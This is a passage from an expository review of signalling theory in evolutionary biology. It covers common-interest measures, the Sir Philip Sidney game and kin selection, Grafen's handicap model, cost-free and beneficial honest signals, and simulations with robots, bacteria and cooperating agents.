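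In a Nash equilibrium, neither the sender nor the receiver can do better by changing only its own strategy. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez sampled 1,500 games at each of the ten possible values of C and searched each game for a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver's acts depended on the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C, but it did not reach 100% even at C = 1, because in some games one act is best in every state. A second measure, K, is how much an agent's ranking of the acts changes from state to state. A receiver with a low K can do well while ignoring the signals, as Noble's blind optimists did.

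A few games had informative equilibria even when C was 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simplified example, shown here with the sender's payoff first in each cell and the receiver's second.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

At the equilibrium, the sender uses signal A in state 1, signal B in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to A with act 1. It responds to B with act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

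A receiver that hears A gets a higher average payoff from act 1 (4.67) than from act 3 (4). It would prefer act 3 in state 1, where the payoff is 6, but a third of A signals come from state 2, where act 3 gives it nothing. In state 1 the sender does better by sending A, which gives it a certain 5, than by sending B, which averages 4. It would prefer act 2, but B leads to act 2 only two-thirds of the time. Each side's ambiguity deters the other from exploiting it. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

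The arrangement is fragile because the receiver averages 2 from any of the three acts when it hears B. It could therefore switch to act 1 for every signal at no loss, and the information would disappear. C also understates the parties' common interest, since act 1 is nearly the best outcome for both in state 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore devised a stricter measure, C*, which also considers whether the parties agree that an act is better or worse than average. They found informative equilibria at C* = 0 too. They do not claim that any exist in constant-sum games, where one party's gain is the other's loss.

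All the zero-interest equilibria they found used three acts, one of them a compromise. No compromise is available when there are only two responses and the sender and receiver have opposite preferences in every state. The sender would always pick the signal less likely to produce the response the receiver wanted, so the receiver would do better by reversing its responses. Noble's game had only two responses, so it could not have had this kind of equilibrium.

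When interests overlap more, the sender can protect its payoff by being vague. In a game from *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. The receiver cannot tell states 1 and 2 apart, so it takes an act that is fairly good for itself in both and ideal for the sender. If the sender used a different signal for each, its payoff in both states would drop from 10 to 2.

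### Exploitation by turns

A population may never evolve to an equilibrium even if the game has one. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, applied replicator dynamics to 1,500 random games at each value of C, starting each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, for a total of 15 million runs. The share of runs that ended with communication rose with C almost exactly as the share of games with informative equilibria had (correlation 0.999).

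At C = 0, communication was still going on at the end of about 10,000 runs, or 2% at most. None of these populations was approaching an informative equilibrium, and most were cycling. In one game, senders used signal 1 mainly in state 3, and receivers exploited this by answering with act 2, which was good for them in that state and bad for the sender. But senders most wanted act 2 in state 2, so more of them began sending signal 1 there. Act 2 then became a poor answer, and receivers moved away from it until senders changed again. Throughout the cycle, the receivers' acts carried between 0.67 and 0.69 bits of information about the state.

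Other runs looked chaotic, and in some of them signalling was perfect about half the time. Huttegger and colleagues report a related result for when sender and receiver have completely opposed interests. No signalling equilibrium exists in that case, but signals carry varying amounts of information as the population keeps changing.

We can learn little about animals from these cases. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added mutation at a rate of 0.5%, no run at C = 0 maintained communication. The chaotic game they examined most closely also depended on strategies recovering from very low frequencies. Perfect signalling disappeared from it once they treated any strategy rarer than one in ten billion as extinct. A strategy can be that rare only in a population of more than ten billion, and few animal populations are that large.

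### What counts as a conflict?

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez suggest that comparing preferences state by state may not reveal the degree of conflict in a game. Noble had raised a similar doubt about his own definition, which counts interests as shared when both animals gain from a response in the high state. That definition compares outcomes, but he also considered which strategy each animal would dictate to the other, if it could, before knowing the state. The sender would want a receiver that always responds, so that it could get a response without calling. The receiver would want an honest sender, so that it never made a wasted trip.

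Those preferences conflict even in the cooperative quarter. In the example with both gains at 5, the sender does better under blind optimism (2.5 against 2) and the receiver does better under honesty (2 against 1.5). If a conflict of interest means that the parties prefer different strategies in each other, then all the honest signalling in Noble's simulations evolved despite a conflict. Noble kept the definition based on outcomes because it identifies the region where signalling evolves. He said it was not yet clear how to interpret his results under the definition based on preferred strategies.

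## Does kinship keep signallers honest?

The fitness of Noble's agents depended only on their own gains and losses, but many animals that signal to each other are related. An animal can pass on its genes by breeding or by helping its relatives breed, since they carry copies of the same genes. Its inclusive fitness combines the two, with a relative's success multiplied by their relatedness, *k*, which is 1 for clones, one half for a parent and its offspring, and 0 for strangers.

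In Noble's food game, a call that loses the sender 1 point and gains the receiver 4 would be worth making to any relative with *k* above 0.25. Noble points out that kinship works here only by changing the payoffs until communication benefits both parties. It is less clear what happens when relatives' interests still conflict, as those of a parent and a well-fed chick do.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

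John Maynard Smith published the standard model of signalling between relatives in 1991. He called it the Sir Philip Sidney game, after the Elizabethan statesman who, lying wounded at Zutphen, gave his water to a soldier in greater need. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe it as a game between a parent and a child. The parent can keep its food or give it to the child, but cannot see whether the child is needy or healthy.

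- A child that gets the food has a fitness of 1. Without it, a needy child has 1 − *a* and a healthy child 1 − *b*, where *a* is larger than *b*.
- A parent that keeps the food has a fitness of 1, and one that gives it away has 1 − *d*.
- A child that signals loses *c*, whether or not the parent responds.

Giving lowers the parent's own fitness by *d* and raises the child's by *a* or *b*, which the parent counts as *ka* or *kb*. It should therefore feed a needy child if *ka* is at least *d*, and refuse a healthy one if *kb* is no more than *d*. Dividing by *k* puts both requirements in one line:

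*a* ≥ *d*/*k* ≥ *b*.

The child gains *a* or *b* from the food, but its parent's loss matters to it as well and counts as *kd*. If parents feed only children that signal, a needy child should signal when *a* is at least *c* + *kd*, and a healthy child should keep quiet when *b* is no more than that:

*a* ≥ *c* + *kd* ≥ *b*.

Honest signalling is an equilibrium when both conditions hold. To keep healthy children from signalling, a signal must reduce the signaller's fitness by at least *b* − *kd*, which is what a healthy child would gain from a successful lie. If the reduction is smaller, signalling can at best be partly honest, in a hybrid equilibrium.

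Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2. The table shows how the parent's interests change with relatedness.

| Relatedness *k* | Parent's gain from feeding a needy child | Parent's gain from feeding a healthy child | Whom the parent should feed | Least honest signal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.14 | neither | none works |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 | needy only | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.05 | needy only | 0.20 |
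| 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.02 | needy only | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.025 | both | none needed |

Signalling is useful only when kinship *k* lies between 0.25 and about 0.67. Below that range the parent never gives, however needy the child, and above it the parent gives without being asked. Within the range, closer kinship lowers the fitness penalty needed to keep signals honest, but only from 0.25 to about 0.17. Some penalty is still needed because a healthy child wants food that its parent would do better to keep.

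A parent and a healthy child disagree whenever *b* lies between *kd* and *d*/*k*. Closer kinship narrows this range from both ends, but removes it only when *k* is 1. With *d* at 0.2, the range is 0.05 to 0.8 for half-siblings (*k* = 0.25) and 0.1 to 0.4 for parent and child (*k* = 0.5), while clones (*k* = 1) have no range of conflict.

If *b* is below *kd*, a healthy child prefers its parent to keep the food, so it has no reason to lie and even a free signal can be honest. Maynard Smith said in an interview that this was fairly obvious, but that he hadn't thought of it until he built the model.

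### Honest, but worse off

Both relatives may be worse off in an honest equilibrium than in one without signalling. Bergstrom and Lachmann's *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (1997) compares the honest equilibrium with the silent equilibrium of the same game, in which no child signals and the parent acts on the average need.

Suppose *k* is 0.5, half of all children are needy, signalling lowers a child's own fitness by 0.20, and the other values are as above. Under honest signalling, inclusive fitness averages 1.2 for the child and 1.275 for the parent. If the parent gave to every child and no child signalled, the averages would be 1.4 and 1.3. Neither side would have a reason to change, because a child that gets the food anyway can only lose by signalling, and an uninformed parent does better to give than to keep. Such a parent resembles Noble's blindly optimistic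 receivers.

The comparison comes out differently if only one child in ten is needy. An uninformed parent then keeps the food, and honest signalling is better for both (1.2 against 1.15 for the child, 1.335 against 1.325 for the parent). The signal has to cost 0.20 in either case, because the temptation to lie depends on what a healthy child would gain, not on how many children are healthy. That proportion does affect the value of the information. When the parent would otherwise give to every child, a signal helps only by preventing wasted gifts to healthy children, so it is less useful when fewer children are healthy.

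Bergstrom and Lachmann found the same problem in a version by the biologists Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen, in which need and signal strength vary continuously. In this version, fully honest signalling leaves both parties worse off than silence whenever *k* is below about 0.82, as it is for nearly all relatives except clones and identical twins. This makes it hard to explain how signalling would have evolved in a population that began without it.

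In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, play the game for 500 rounds. When relatedness was 0.8 and giving did the donor little harm, 94.6% of donors learned always to give. When relatedness was 0.5 and giving did the donor great harm, 97.1% learned never to give. In both cases, beneficiaries most often learned to stay silent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling, but their design cannot support so broad a claim, because each beneficiary was either needy or not needy for the whole run, which left a signal nothing to reveal.

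### Free signals for broad categories

Full honesty reduces signallers' fitness partly because it is so detailed. If every level of need has its own signal, each signaller can gain by appearing slightly needier than it is, so each signal of greater need must reduce fitness more than the last to prevent this. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, proved that stable signalling does not require this much detail. Several levels of need can share one signal, provided that every level between them uses it too.

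In one of their settings, a signaller without the resource has a fitness of 0.3 (desperate), 0.6 (needy) or 0.9 (healthy), all equally likely. A donor that gives the resource away has a fitness of 0.7 if it is badly off or 0.9 if it is well off. If relatedness is 0.5 and each level of need has its own signal, the desperate signal must reduce the signaller's fitness by at least 0.15 to stop the needy from copying it. If the desperate and the needy share a signal, it has to deter only the healthy, and a reduction of 0.025 is enough. However, badly off donors then give to nobody, because they would give only to the desperate and can't tell them from the needy.

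When need varies continuously, signalling can be stable even if signals don't reduce the signaller's fitness. In one example, signaller and donor have a relatedness of 0.5. Each has a fitness of 1 with the resource and, without it, a fitness that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The signaller can send "needy" or "not needy", and neither signal reduces its fitness. Signalling is stable if signallers whose fitness without the resource is below about 0.93 send "needy" and the rest send "not needy".

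The signal changes the decision only of donors between 0.73 and 0.98, because those below always keep the resource and those above always give it. The donors in between would lose an average of 0.14 by giving, which the signaller counts as 0.07. A signaller above 0.93 has less than 0.07 to gain from the resource, so it prefers these donors to keep it and truthfully signals that it is not needy. A signaller at 0.9 has more to gain, so it sends the strongest signal available, the same one that a signaller close to death sends.

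Such a signal can be very coarse. In this example, 93% of signallers say the same thing, although a quarter of donors still act on the signal. Closer relatives can convey more with a cost-free signal. For clones, the dividing line is 0.5, which splits signallers evenly, while at *k* = 0.25 only those above 0.98 would say that they are not needy.

In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998) used cost-free signalling of this kind to address the field finding that begging takes nestling birds little energy. Some researchers had concluded from this finding that the theory of costly signals did not apply to nestlings. Bergstrom and Lachmann replied that signalling theory also allows for low-cost or cost-free signals between relatives.

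A later paper, *On the evolutionary stability of zero-cost pooled-equilibrium signals*, argues that such arrangements would not last. If a signal can vary continuously in form, the neediest animals in a shared category would benefit from a variant that set them apart, and the category would break up. Only a physical limit on the variety of signals would prevent this, and the paper also argues that such limits are uncommon in nature.

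### Neighbours as relatives and as rivals

In most simulations nobody sets *k* directly, and relatives meet because agents breed and signal among their neighbours. Ackley and Littman credited kinship with the honesty they saw, as did Oliphant. But playing Noble's food game on a grid did not produce signalling when it left the caller worse off, which is the case where kinship should have helped.

In *Adaptive Factors in the Evolution of Signalling Systems*, Noble, Di Paolo and Bullock explain why living among relatives need not favour helping them. When offspring settle close to their parents, an animal's neighbours are its relatives, but they also compete with it for food and space. An alarm call that saves a sister leaves less room for the caller's own young and its other kin. In several mathematical models published in 1992, the extra competition can cancel the benefit of the extra relatedness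 if animals help and disperse over the same distance. The effects need not cancel when the two distances differ.

In *A little more than kind and less than kin*, Di Paolo (1999) criticised "the unwarranted use of kin selection in spatial models of communication". He then studied his own model in *Ecological symmetry breaking can favour the evolution of altruism*. In this model, an animal that has found food gives signal O or E, and a second animal responds with O or E. If the signal and response differ, the animals share the food equally. If they match, the finder has distracted the other animal and keeps more than half. Genes fix both an animal's signal and its response, so there are four types, and each type shares food equally with only two of the four.

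Di Paolo studied a series of versions of the model, adding one complication at a time. In an infinite, well-mixed population, the four types replaced one another in an endless cycle, somewhat like rock, paper and scissors, and finders shared half the time, as they would by chance. A finite population with random noise settled into two types, but finders still shared half the time. In equations that spread the population over space, the animals formed clusters, but finders again shared no more often than chance.

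Sharing rose above chance only when he simulated separate individuals, each with a location in space. It was most common when the finder could gain little by distracting the other animal. It fell steadily as that gain grew, reaching the chance level when a successful distraction left the finder with about 65% of the food.

The shape of the clusters explains this. Offspring born near the edge often landed outside, found no partners and died before breeding, so most lasting lineages began near the centre. Animals at the centre interacted more often, but over poorer food, and were more often the responder. Selfish types could invade there, but once they became slightly more common, they could not get enough energy and died out locally. The sharers then refilled the gap, or the gap split the cluster in two. This outcome depended on treating the animals as separate individuals. In the equations,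 a tiny fraction of a selfish animal could survive in the gap and multiply once the food recovered.

Noble and colleagues could not establish that relatedness was responsible. A simple estimate of genetic relatedness in the simulation was inconclusive. They accept that the result might count as kin selection if the measure of relatedness also accounted for crowding, and that one could equally call it reciprocity. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but Di Paolo's objection holds against anyone who infers kin selection just because the agents live near their relatives. Di Paolo's model also shows less about honesty than about generosity, because an agent's signal never varies with the food or anything else, so a receiver cannot learn about the world from it.

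### Robots and bacteria

A cleaner test sets relatedness directly and lets agents compete to breed across the whole population, so that helping a relative does not mainly crowd out other relatives. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues did this with simulated robots in colonies of ten in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007). The robots searched an arena for food while avoiding poison, and the two looked the same from a distance. Each robot could emit a blue light visible to others. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it risked losing its own place.

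Floreano and colleagues made colonies of either clones or unrelated robots, and bred from either the best individuals or the best colonies. In three of the four combinations, the robots evolved useful signals and gathered more food than robots whose lights were disabled. In the fourth, unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved to light up far from the food, and did worse than if they had been unable to signal. Unrelated robots became helpful when whole colonies succeeded or failed together, so kinship was only one way of giving robots a common interest in this experiment.

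Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, then varied relatedness by degrees while always breeding from the best individuals. They formed groups of eight from different mixtures of clones, giving relatedness values of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1, and evolved 30 populations at each value for 500 generations. They measured reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how well the direction of the brightest blue light predicted the direction of the food. Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), and so did foraging performance (0.64). Performance did not rise significantly with relatedness among robots that could not see blue light, which suggests that signalling caused the improvement. These robots' lights still gave away some information about the food's location by accident. Unrelated robots that could see one another's lights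 evolved to give away less.

How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were, and it showed no significant correlation with relatedness when producing light carried no penalty. Mitri and colleagues see the same problem in field studies. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, and ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives. Researchers have taken both as evidence that kinship promotes honesty. But a begging chick takes food from its nest-mates and a calling squirrel protects its neighbours, so consideration for relatives should by itself make chicks beg less and squirrels call more.

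Bacteria breed fast enough for researchers to test the effect of relatedness on evolution in living populations. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown*, found that signalling between bacteria declined when relatedness was low, and also when they added artificial signal, which made the bacteria's own signals less informative. Theory had predicted coercion at intermediate relatedness, where some bacteria would use signals to push others into behaviour that benefited the signaller, but they found no evidence of it. The mutants that spread both signalled less and responded less, whereas Floreano's unrelated robots mostly still approached the lights that misled them. Coercion works only if receivers keep responding, and the bacteria may have stopped too readily for signallers to benefit.

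## Does a signal have to be costly to be honest?

In the Sir Philip Sidney game, kinship lowers the cost that keeps a signal honest but rarely removes it. Many biologists took models of this kind to show that signals are honest because they are costly. Later work separated two costs that this claim conflates: the cost of a signal to an honest sender and the cost the same signal would have for a dishonest one. For signalling to stay honest, a dishonest signal must cost its sender more than it gains, but an honest signal can in principle cost nothing.

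### From Zahavi's test to Grafen's model

Zahavi argued in 1975 that long trains filter out weak males, because weak males with long trains die before they can breed. Richard Dawkins objected that, by this logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Penn and Számadó review three early models of Zahavi's argument, none of which supported it. In the first, the offspring of choosy females inherited the burden along with the quality, and choosiness soon became a disadvantage.

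In 1977 Zahavi added that males adjust their displays to their condition, and that a display of a given size burdens a strong male less than a weak one. Penn and Számadó treat this as a separate hypothesis, because a male that adjusts his display limits his losses, whereas under the original idea he had to waste something.

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, put the argument into mathematical form. A male has a quality *q*, which females cannot see, and a level of advertising *a*, which they can. A female uses the advertising to assess his quality as *p*, and loses fitness if *p* differs from *q*. Grafen made three main assumptions about the male's fitness:

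- More advertising lowers it, if females' assessment of him stays the same.
- A higher assessment raises it.
- The cost of a little more advertising, divided by the benefit of a slightly higher assessment, is smaller for better males.

He proved that under these conditions and some technical ones, there is an evolutionarily stable outcome in which better males advertise more and females assess every male correctly.

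In one of his examples, a male's fitness is *p*ʳ*q*ᵃ. The second part, *q*ᵃ, is his chance of surviving, which falls as he advertises more. The first part is his success with females if he survives, and a larger *r* means that females are choosier. If *r* is 3, the worst male has a quality of 0.2 and the lowest possible level of advertising is 1, the stable level is

*a* = 1 − 3 ln(ln *q* / ln 0.2).

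The table gives the results for three males, with fitness multiplied by 1,000.

| Quality *q* | Advertising *a* | Chance of survival | Fitness if honest | Fitness if he advertises like the best male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.21 | 109 | 109 |

The best male's honest signal cuts his chance of survival from 80% to 21%. A middling male that copied it would attract many females if he survived, but his chance of surviving would be under 1%. A field biologist might miss this harm entirely, because the showiest males survive about as well as the plainest. Grafen warned against looking for handicaps by checking whether showier animals do worse.

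He then reversed the argument. If females respond to an honest signal, they will rate a male more highly when he advertises a little more. At a stable outcome no male gains by doing so, so the extra advertising must harm him at least as much as it helps him. Better males advertise more than worse ones, so advertising must do them relatively less harm. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap" and that Zahavi had been right. According to Penn and Számadó, this paper turned a widely criticised idea into the leading explanation of honest signals.

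### When honest senders pay more than liars would

Grafen's third assumption concerns a ratio of cost to benefit, so cost alone cannot settle whether a signal is honest. This is easier to see in the two-state game that Hurd published in 1995. A favourable response is worth V to every sender, and the signal costs CH to a sender in the high state and CL to one in the low state. As Bullock restates Hurd's result, honesty is stable if

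CL > V > CH.

CH, the cost of signalling for high-state senders, can be zero or negative, in which case they would lose nothing by signalling even if nobody responded. A signal can also cost low-state senders more and still fail to separate the two kinds of sender. Suppose a response is worth V = 40 to either kind. If signalling costs high-state senders 20 and low-state senders 30, both gain by signalling when receivers respond. If the costs are 50 and 60, neither does.

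Bullock let the value of the response depend on the sender's state as well. Honesty is then stable if

VH > CH and CL > VL.

A signal can be honest even if it costs an honest signaller more than it would cost a liar. Suppose food is worth 50 to a hungry chick and 30 to a fed one, and begging costs the hungry chick 45 and the fed chick 35. The hungry chick gains 5 by begging and the fed chick would lose 5, so begging is honest. If we swap both the food values and the costs, begging costs the fed chick more, as Zahavi's 1977 condition requires, but only the fed chick gains by begging.

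Such cases are biologically plausible. If begging is a greater burden for a weak chick because it has little energy to spare, a worm is presumably worth more to that chick for the same reason. Bullock found the same logic in Grafen's model, where honesty can be stable even when advertising is a greater burden for better males, if a higher assessment is also worth more to them.

Bullock then ran his grid simulation with each of 576 pairs of costs (by his count) and three pairs of values for the response. The only kind of signalling his stability analysis had predicted was fully honest. The table shows what evolved when the response was worth at least as much to low-state senders as to high-state ones.

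| Who gains by signalling to a Believer? | Senders | Receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-state senders | Honest | Believers |
| Both, but high-state senders gain more | Changing mixture of Honest and Bluffer | Mostly Believers |
| Both, but low-state senders gain more | Mostly Cynics, with bursts of Bluffers | No settled strategy |
| Only low-state senders, or neither | Cynics | No settled strategy |

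The second row is the fluctuating mixture that the stability analysis had missed. Bullock called it conventional signalling, biologists' term for signals whose reliability does not depend on the cost of making them. Here feedback from receivers limits bluffing.

When the response was worth more to high-state senders, a fifth outcome appeared, the mixture of mostly Cynics and Non-Believers in which some random populations got stuck. This mixture replaced both outcomes in which signalling had largely disappeared, and sometimes replaced signalling too. Bullock later built an evolutionary simulation of Grafen's continuous model, described in *A continuous evolutionary simulation model of the attainability of honest signalling equilibria*.

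### Advertising inherited quality

Bullock's senders did not inherit their state, and most models that supported the handicap principle likewise left quality to the environment. But a male sage grouse gives his mate nothing except sperm, so if his display advertises anything useful to her, it must be his genes. Noble (1999), in *Sexual signalling in an artificial population*, simulated this case to test a mathematical model by Iwasa, Pomiankowski and Nee. They had distinguished three versions of the handicap principle:

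- In the pure version, a male grows the ornament his genes specify, and weak males with large ornaments tend to die before they can breed. This is Zahavi's 1975 filter.
- In the conditional version, a weak male grows a smaller ornament than his genes specify.
- In the revealing version, every male grows the specified ornament, but weak males cannot keep theirs intact.

Iwasa and his colleagues concluded that only the conditional and revealing versions could work. But to solve their equations, they treated the genetic links between ornament, preference and quality as fixed and positive, whereas in Noble's simulation those links could evolve.

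Each of Noble's animals carried genes for ornament size, female preference and viability, all between 0 and 1. Males with large ornaments and females with strong preferences were less likely to survive. A surviving female met eight males and, depending on her preference, mated with either the one with the largest ornament or one chosen at random. Mutation tended to lower viability, which stopped males from all becoming alike.

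Noble made ornaments proportionally more dangerous for weaker males. At one setting his formula allows, a half-sized ornament lowers a strong male's chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.53, and an average male's from 0.5 to 0.11.

All three versions worked under some conditions. In the pure version, which is closest to Zahavi's original idea, females evolved a preference for large ornaments even though it reduced their own survival. Ornament size was modestly correlated with viability, but only when ornaments had some cost and the cost was not too high. Noble stressed that all his results depended on the assumption that ornaments cost weak males more.

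In the conditional and revealing versions, ornaments were most informative when they cost nothing. Noble thought this unsurprising, because a weak male in these versions cannot display a full-sized ornament, whatever his genes specify. He also thought it odd to call a signal a handicap if it is most reliable when it has no cost.

### The cost of a lie

In Grafen's model, each increase in a male's advertising has a cost, even up to his honest level. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that signals can be honest without this cost. In its simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality, at no cost.

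The cost of a lie does not have to be so drastic. Suppose a male gains 1 point of fitness for each unit of quality he claims, and his true quality is 5. He will stop at 5 if claiming a sixth unit costs him more than 1 point. The first five units can cost anything up to 1 point each, so his honest signal could cost 4.5 points, at 0.9 per unit, or nothing at all. He is honest in both cases because the cost per unit rises above 1 point once he exceeds his true quality.

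Lachmann and colleagues constructed smooth cost functions of this kind for two standard models. Honest signals cost less than 0.01 in a version of Grafen's model and less than 0.001 in Charles Godfray's model of begging chicks. Both original models had predicted substantial costs, which Lachmann and colleagues traced to assumptions about how cost varies. Godfray assumed that a given signal costs every chick the same, and Grafen assumed in his example that survival takes the form *q*ᵃ.

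An honest signal can be free only if the cost of signalling rises abruptly at each sender's own true level, and many costs are unlikely to do that. Lachmann and colleagues therefore did not conclude that honest signals in nature are usually free. If begging is dangerous mainly because predators hear it, the danger is probably much the same for hungry and fed chicks. Honest begging should then be costly, as Godfray's model predicts. Lachmann and colleagues expected the same of the peacock's train, because the cost of growing and carrying it depends on the bird's physiology.

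Field biologists therefore learn little about why animals signal honestly by measuring the cost of honest signals. A better test is to make an animal's signal misleading and see what happens to the animal. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a 2017 study of a cooperative fish, also argues for manipulating signals.

### Free and beneficial signals

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the full range of costs that are compatible with honesty. In their model, a signaller of quality *q* asks for an amount *z* of some resource, and the receiver would do best to give it ẑ. The signaller's fitness is the benefit *B* it gets from the resource plus a "trade-off function" *T*, which gives the other effects of asking for that amount. For honesty to be stable, *T* must have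 the form

*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(ẑ)(*z* − ẑ) − [½*B*″(ẑ) + ε](*z* − ẑ)² + …

The second term makes the signaller lose as much as it gains by asking for slightly more than ẑ. The third, with ε above zero, makes the signaller do worse if it asks for either more or less than ẑ. The first, *D*(*q*), is the signal's effect on an honest signaller's fitness, not counting the resource. It is the same whatever the signaller asks for, so it can be negative, zero or positive without changing which request is best. The honest signal is then costly, free or beneficial, respectively.

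Számadó and colleagues derived cost-free and beneficial signals in models that multiply fitness components too, including Grafen's. A beneficial signal would help its owner even if no receiver responded. They cite evidence that peacocks with longer trains take off faster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the train is a burden. They trace the costly signals in earlier models to two added assumptions: that cost always rises with the strength of the signal, and that the worst signallers make no signal and bear no cost.

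This result disproves the claim that honest signals must be costly, but it does not show how often real ones are cost-free. It identifies cost functions that would support honesty but does not establish which of them exist in nature. Számadó and colleagues also acknowledge that the model permits strange cases in which the strength of the signal does not rise or fall steadily with quality, so a receiver could not reliably infer quality from the signal. The second term in the formula means that wherever a signaller would like more than it gets, asking for more must still be costly.

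*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) illustrates that last point with an experiment in which 196 students played a signalling game for money. Each signaller was of high or low quality, chose a weak or a strong signal, and earned 1,200 forints if the receiver gave them the resource. In some treatments, the strong signal cost low-quality signallers 1,500 forints more than the weak one, but cost high-quality signallers only 200 more. In others, the extra cost was the same for both types, either 1,500 forints or nothing. The experimenters also varied the price of the strong signal itself for high-quality signallers, who paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or earned 100 for sending it.

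The difference in the strong signal's price between high- and low-quality signallers affected honesty much more than the price that high-quality signallers paid. Signalling was very honest even when high-quality signallers earned money by sending the strong signal, provided that it was relatively expensive for low-quality signallers. But in that treatment high-quality signallers received 100 forints for the strong signal and would have received 300 for the weak one, so choosing the strong signal still meant giving up 200 forints.

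The experiment counts against only the crudest form of the handicap principle. In one treatment, high-quality signallers paid 100 forints and low-quality signallers paid nothing, whichever signal they chose. The experimenters took the principle to predict honesty in this treatment, but a defender who accepts Zahavi's 1977 argument would not expect it, since lying cost low-quality signallers nothing.

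In a broader defence of costly signalling theory, Grafen and two co-authors argued in 2014 that the theory explains why honesty evolves, while physical limits on what a weak animal can display are one mechanism that produces it. Later work with the same co-authors placed signals on a continuum from free cues to costly handicaps. Számadó and colleagues accept the continuum but extend it to beneficial signals, and they deny that costly signalling theory explains honesty in general.

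The two assumptions they criticise are also reasonable for some traits. If a bigger ornament always reduces survival more than a smaller one, and the worst males grow none, then honest ornaments will be costly. Fieldwork is needed to determine whether real ornaments fit that description. Kane and Zollman similarly note that the Sir Philip Sidney game shows only that costs could stabilise honesty in theory.

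Part of the disagreement is over what the handicap principle means. Penn and Számadó take it to mean that signals evolve because they are wasteful, a claim no model supports. In Grafen's model, males advertise despite the cost, and each advertises only as much as is worth the cost to him. The critics agree with the principle if it means only that a false signal must cost more than it gains, but that reading gives no reason to expect signals to be wasteful.

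### Making liars pay

A signal that takes few resources to produce can still be risky to fake if other animals punish liars. Male sparrows have dark throat patches that indicate how well they fight. Growing a larger patch takes very few resources, but other sparrows attack birds whose patches exaggerate their strength. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, distinguishes such retaliation from loss of reputation, as when ground squirrels and vervet monkeys ignore individuals that often give unreliable signals.

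Lachmann and colleagues use this difference to predict that low-cost signals will be common where interests coincide or receivers can check a claim, and costly ones where neither is true. A sparrow can test whether a rival's patch is honest by starting a fight, but a peahen cannot check a male's genes before she mates, and by the time her chicks reveal them she can no longer punish him.

Punishment may also last longer than a production cost. If a signal takes a lot of resources to grow, selection favours senders that can grow it with fewer, and the signal may eventually become easy to fake. Senders can't reduce punishment in this way because receivers impose it.

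Honest animals sometimes incur that cost too. If an attack lowers a sparrow's fitness by 10 points and rivals misread honest patches 5% of the time, an honest sparrow loses an average of half a point per encounter. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect punishment to favour precise signals that are hard to misread.

The punishment explanation is weakest in accounting for why a bird would punish a liar. Attacking one takes energy and risks injury, while other birds share the benefit. Lachmann and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would have to explain why punishment is stable, but they offer no formal model of it. Penn and Számadó add that honesty maintained by punishment does not support the handicap principle, although researchers often assume it does.

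### Costly signals with nothing to reveal

Costly signals can also evolve when they carry no information about the sender's quality. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, 1,800 agents had 100 signals available, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. Agents inherited a tendency to use particular signals and a rule that set, for each signal, whether to cooperate with a partner who used it. The signals had no built-in meaning, and all agents were equal in quality.

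The agents played one of three games for 100,000 generations. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, nearly all of them came to cooperate and mostly used low-cost signals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game, where defecting against a cooperator earns more, cooperation survived but remained less common than defection. Costly signals persisted in all three games. A signal's net benefit (its payoff minus its cost) often predicted how common it was better than its cost alone did.

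Selection acts on net payoff, so an expensive, meaningless signal can spread if its benefit exceeds its cost. The proposed explanation for the benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma is that a new signal attracts cooperation for a while, before agents that exploit cooperators also adopt it. A simplified calculation that left out this temporary advantage predicted that cooperation would collapse. Adding a bonus for rare signals to the calculation restored partial cooperation.

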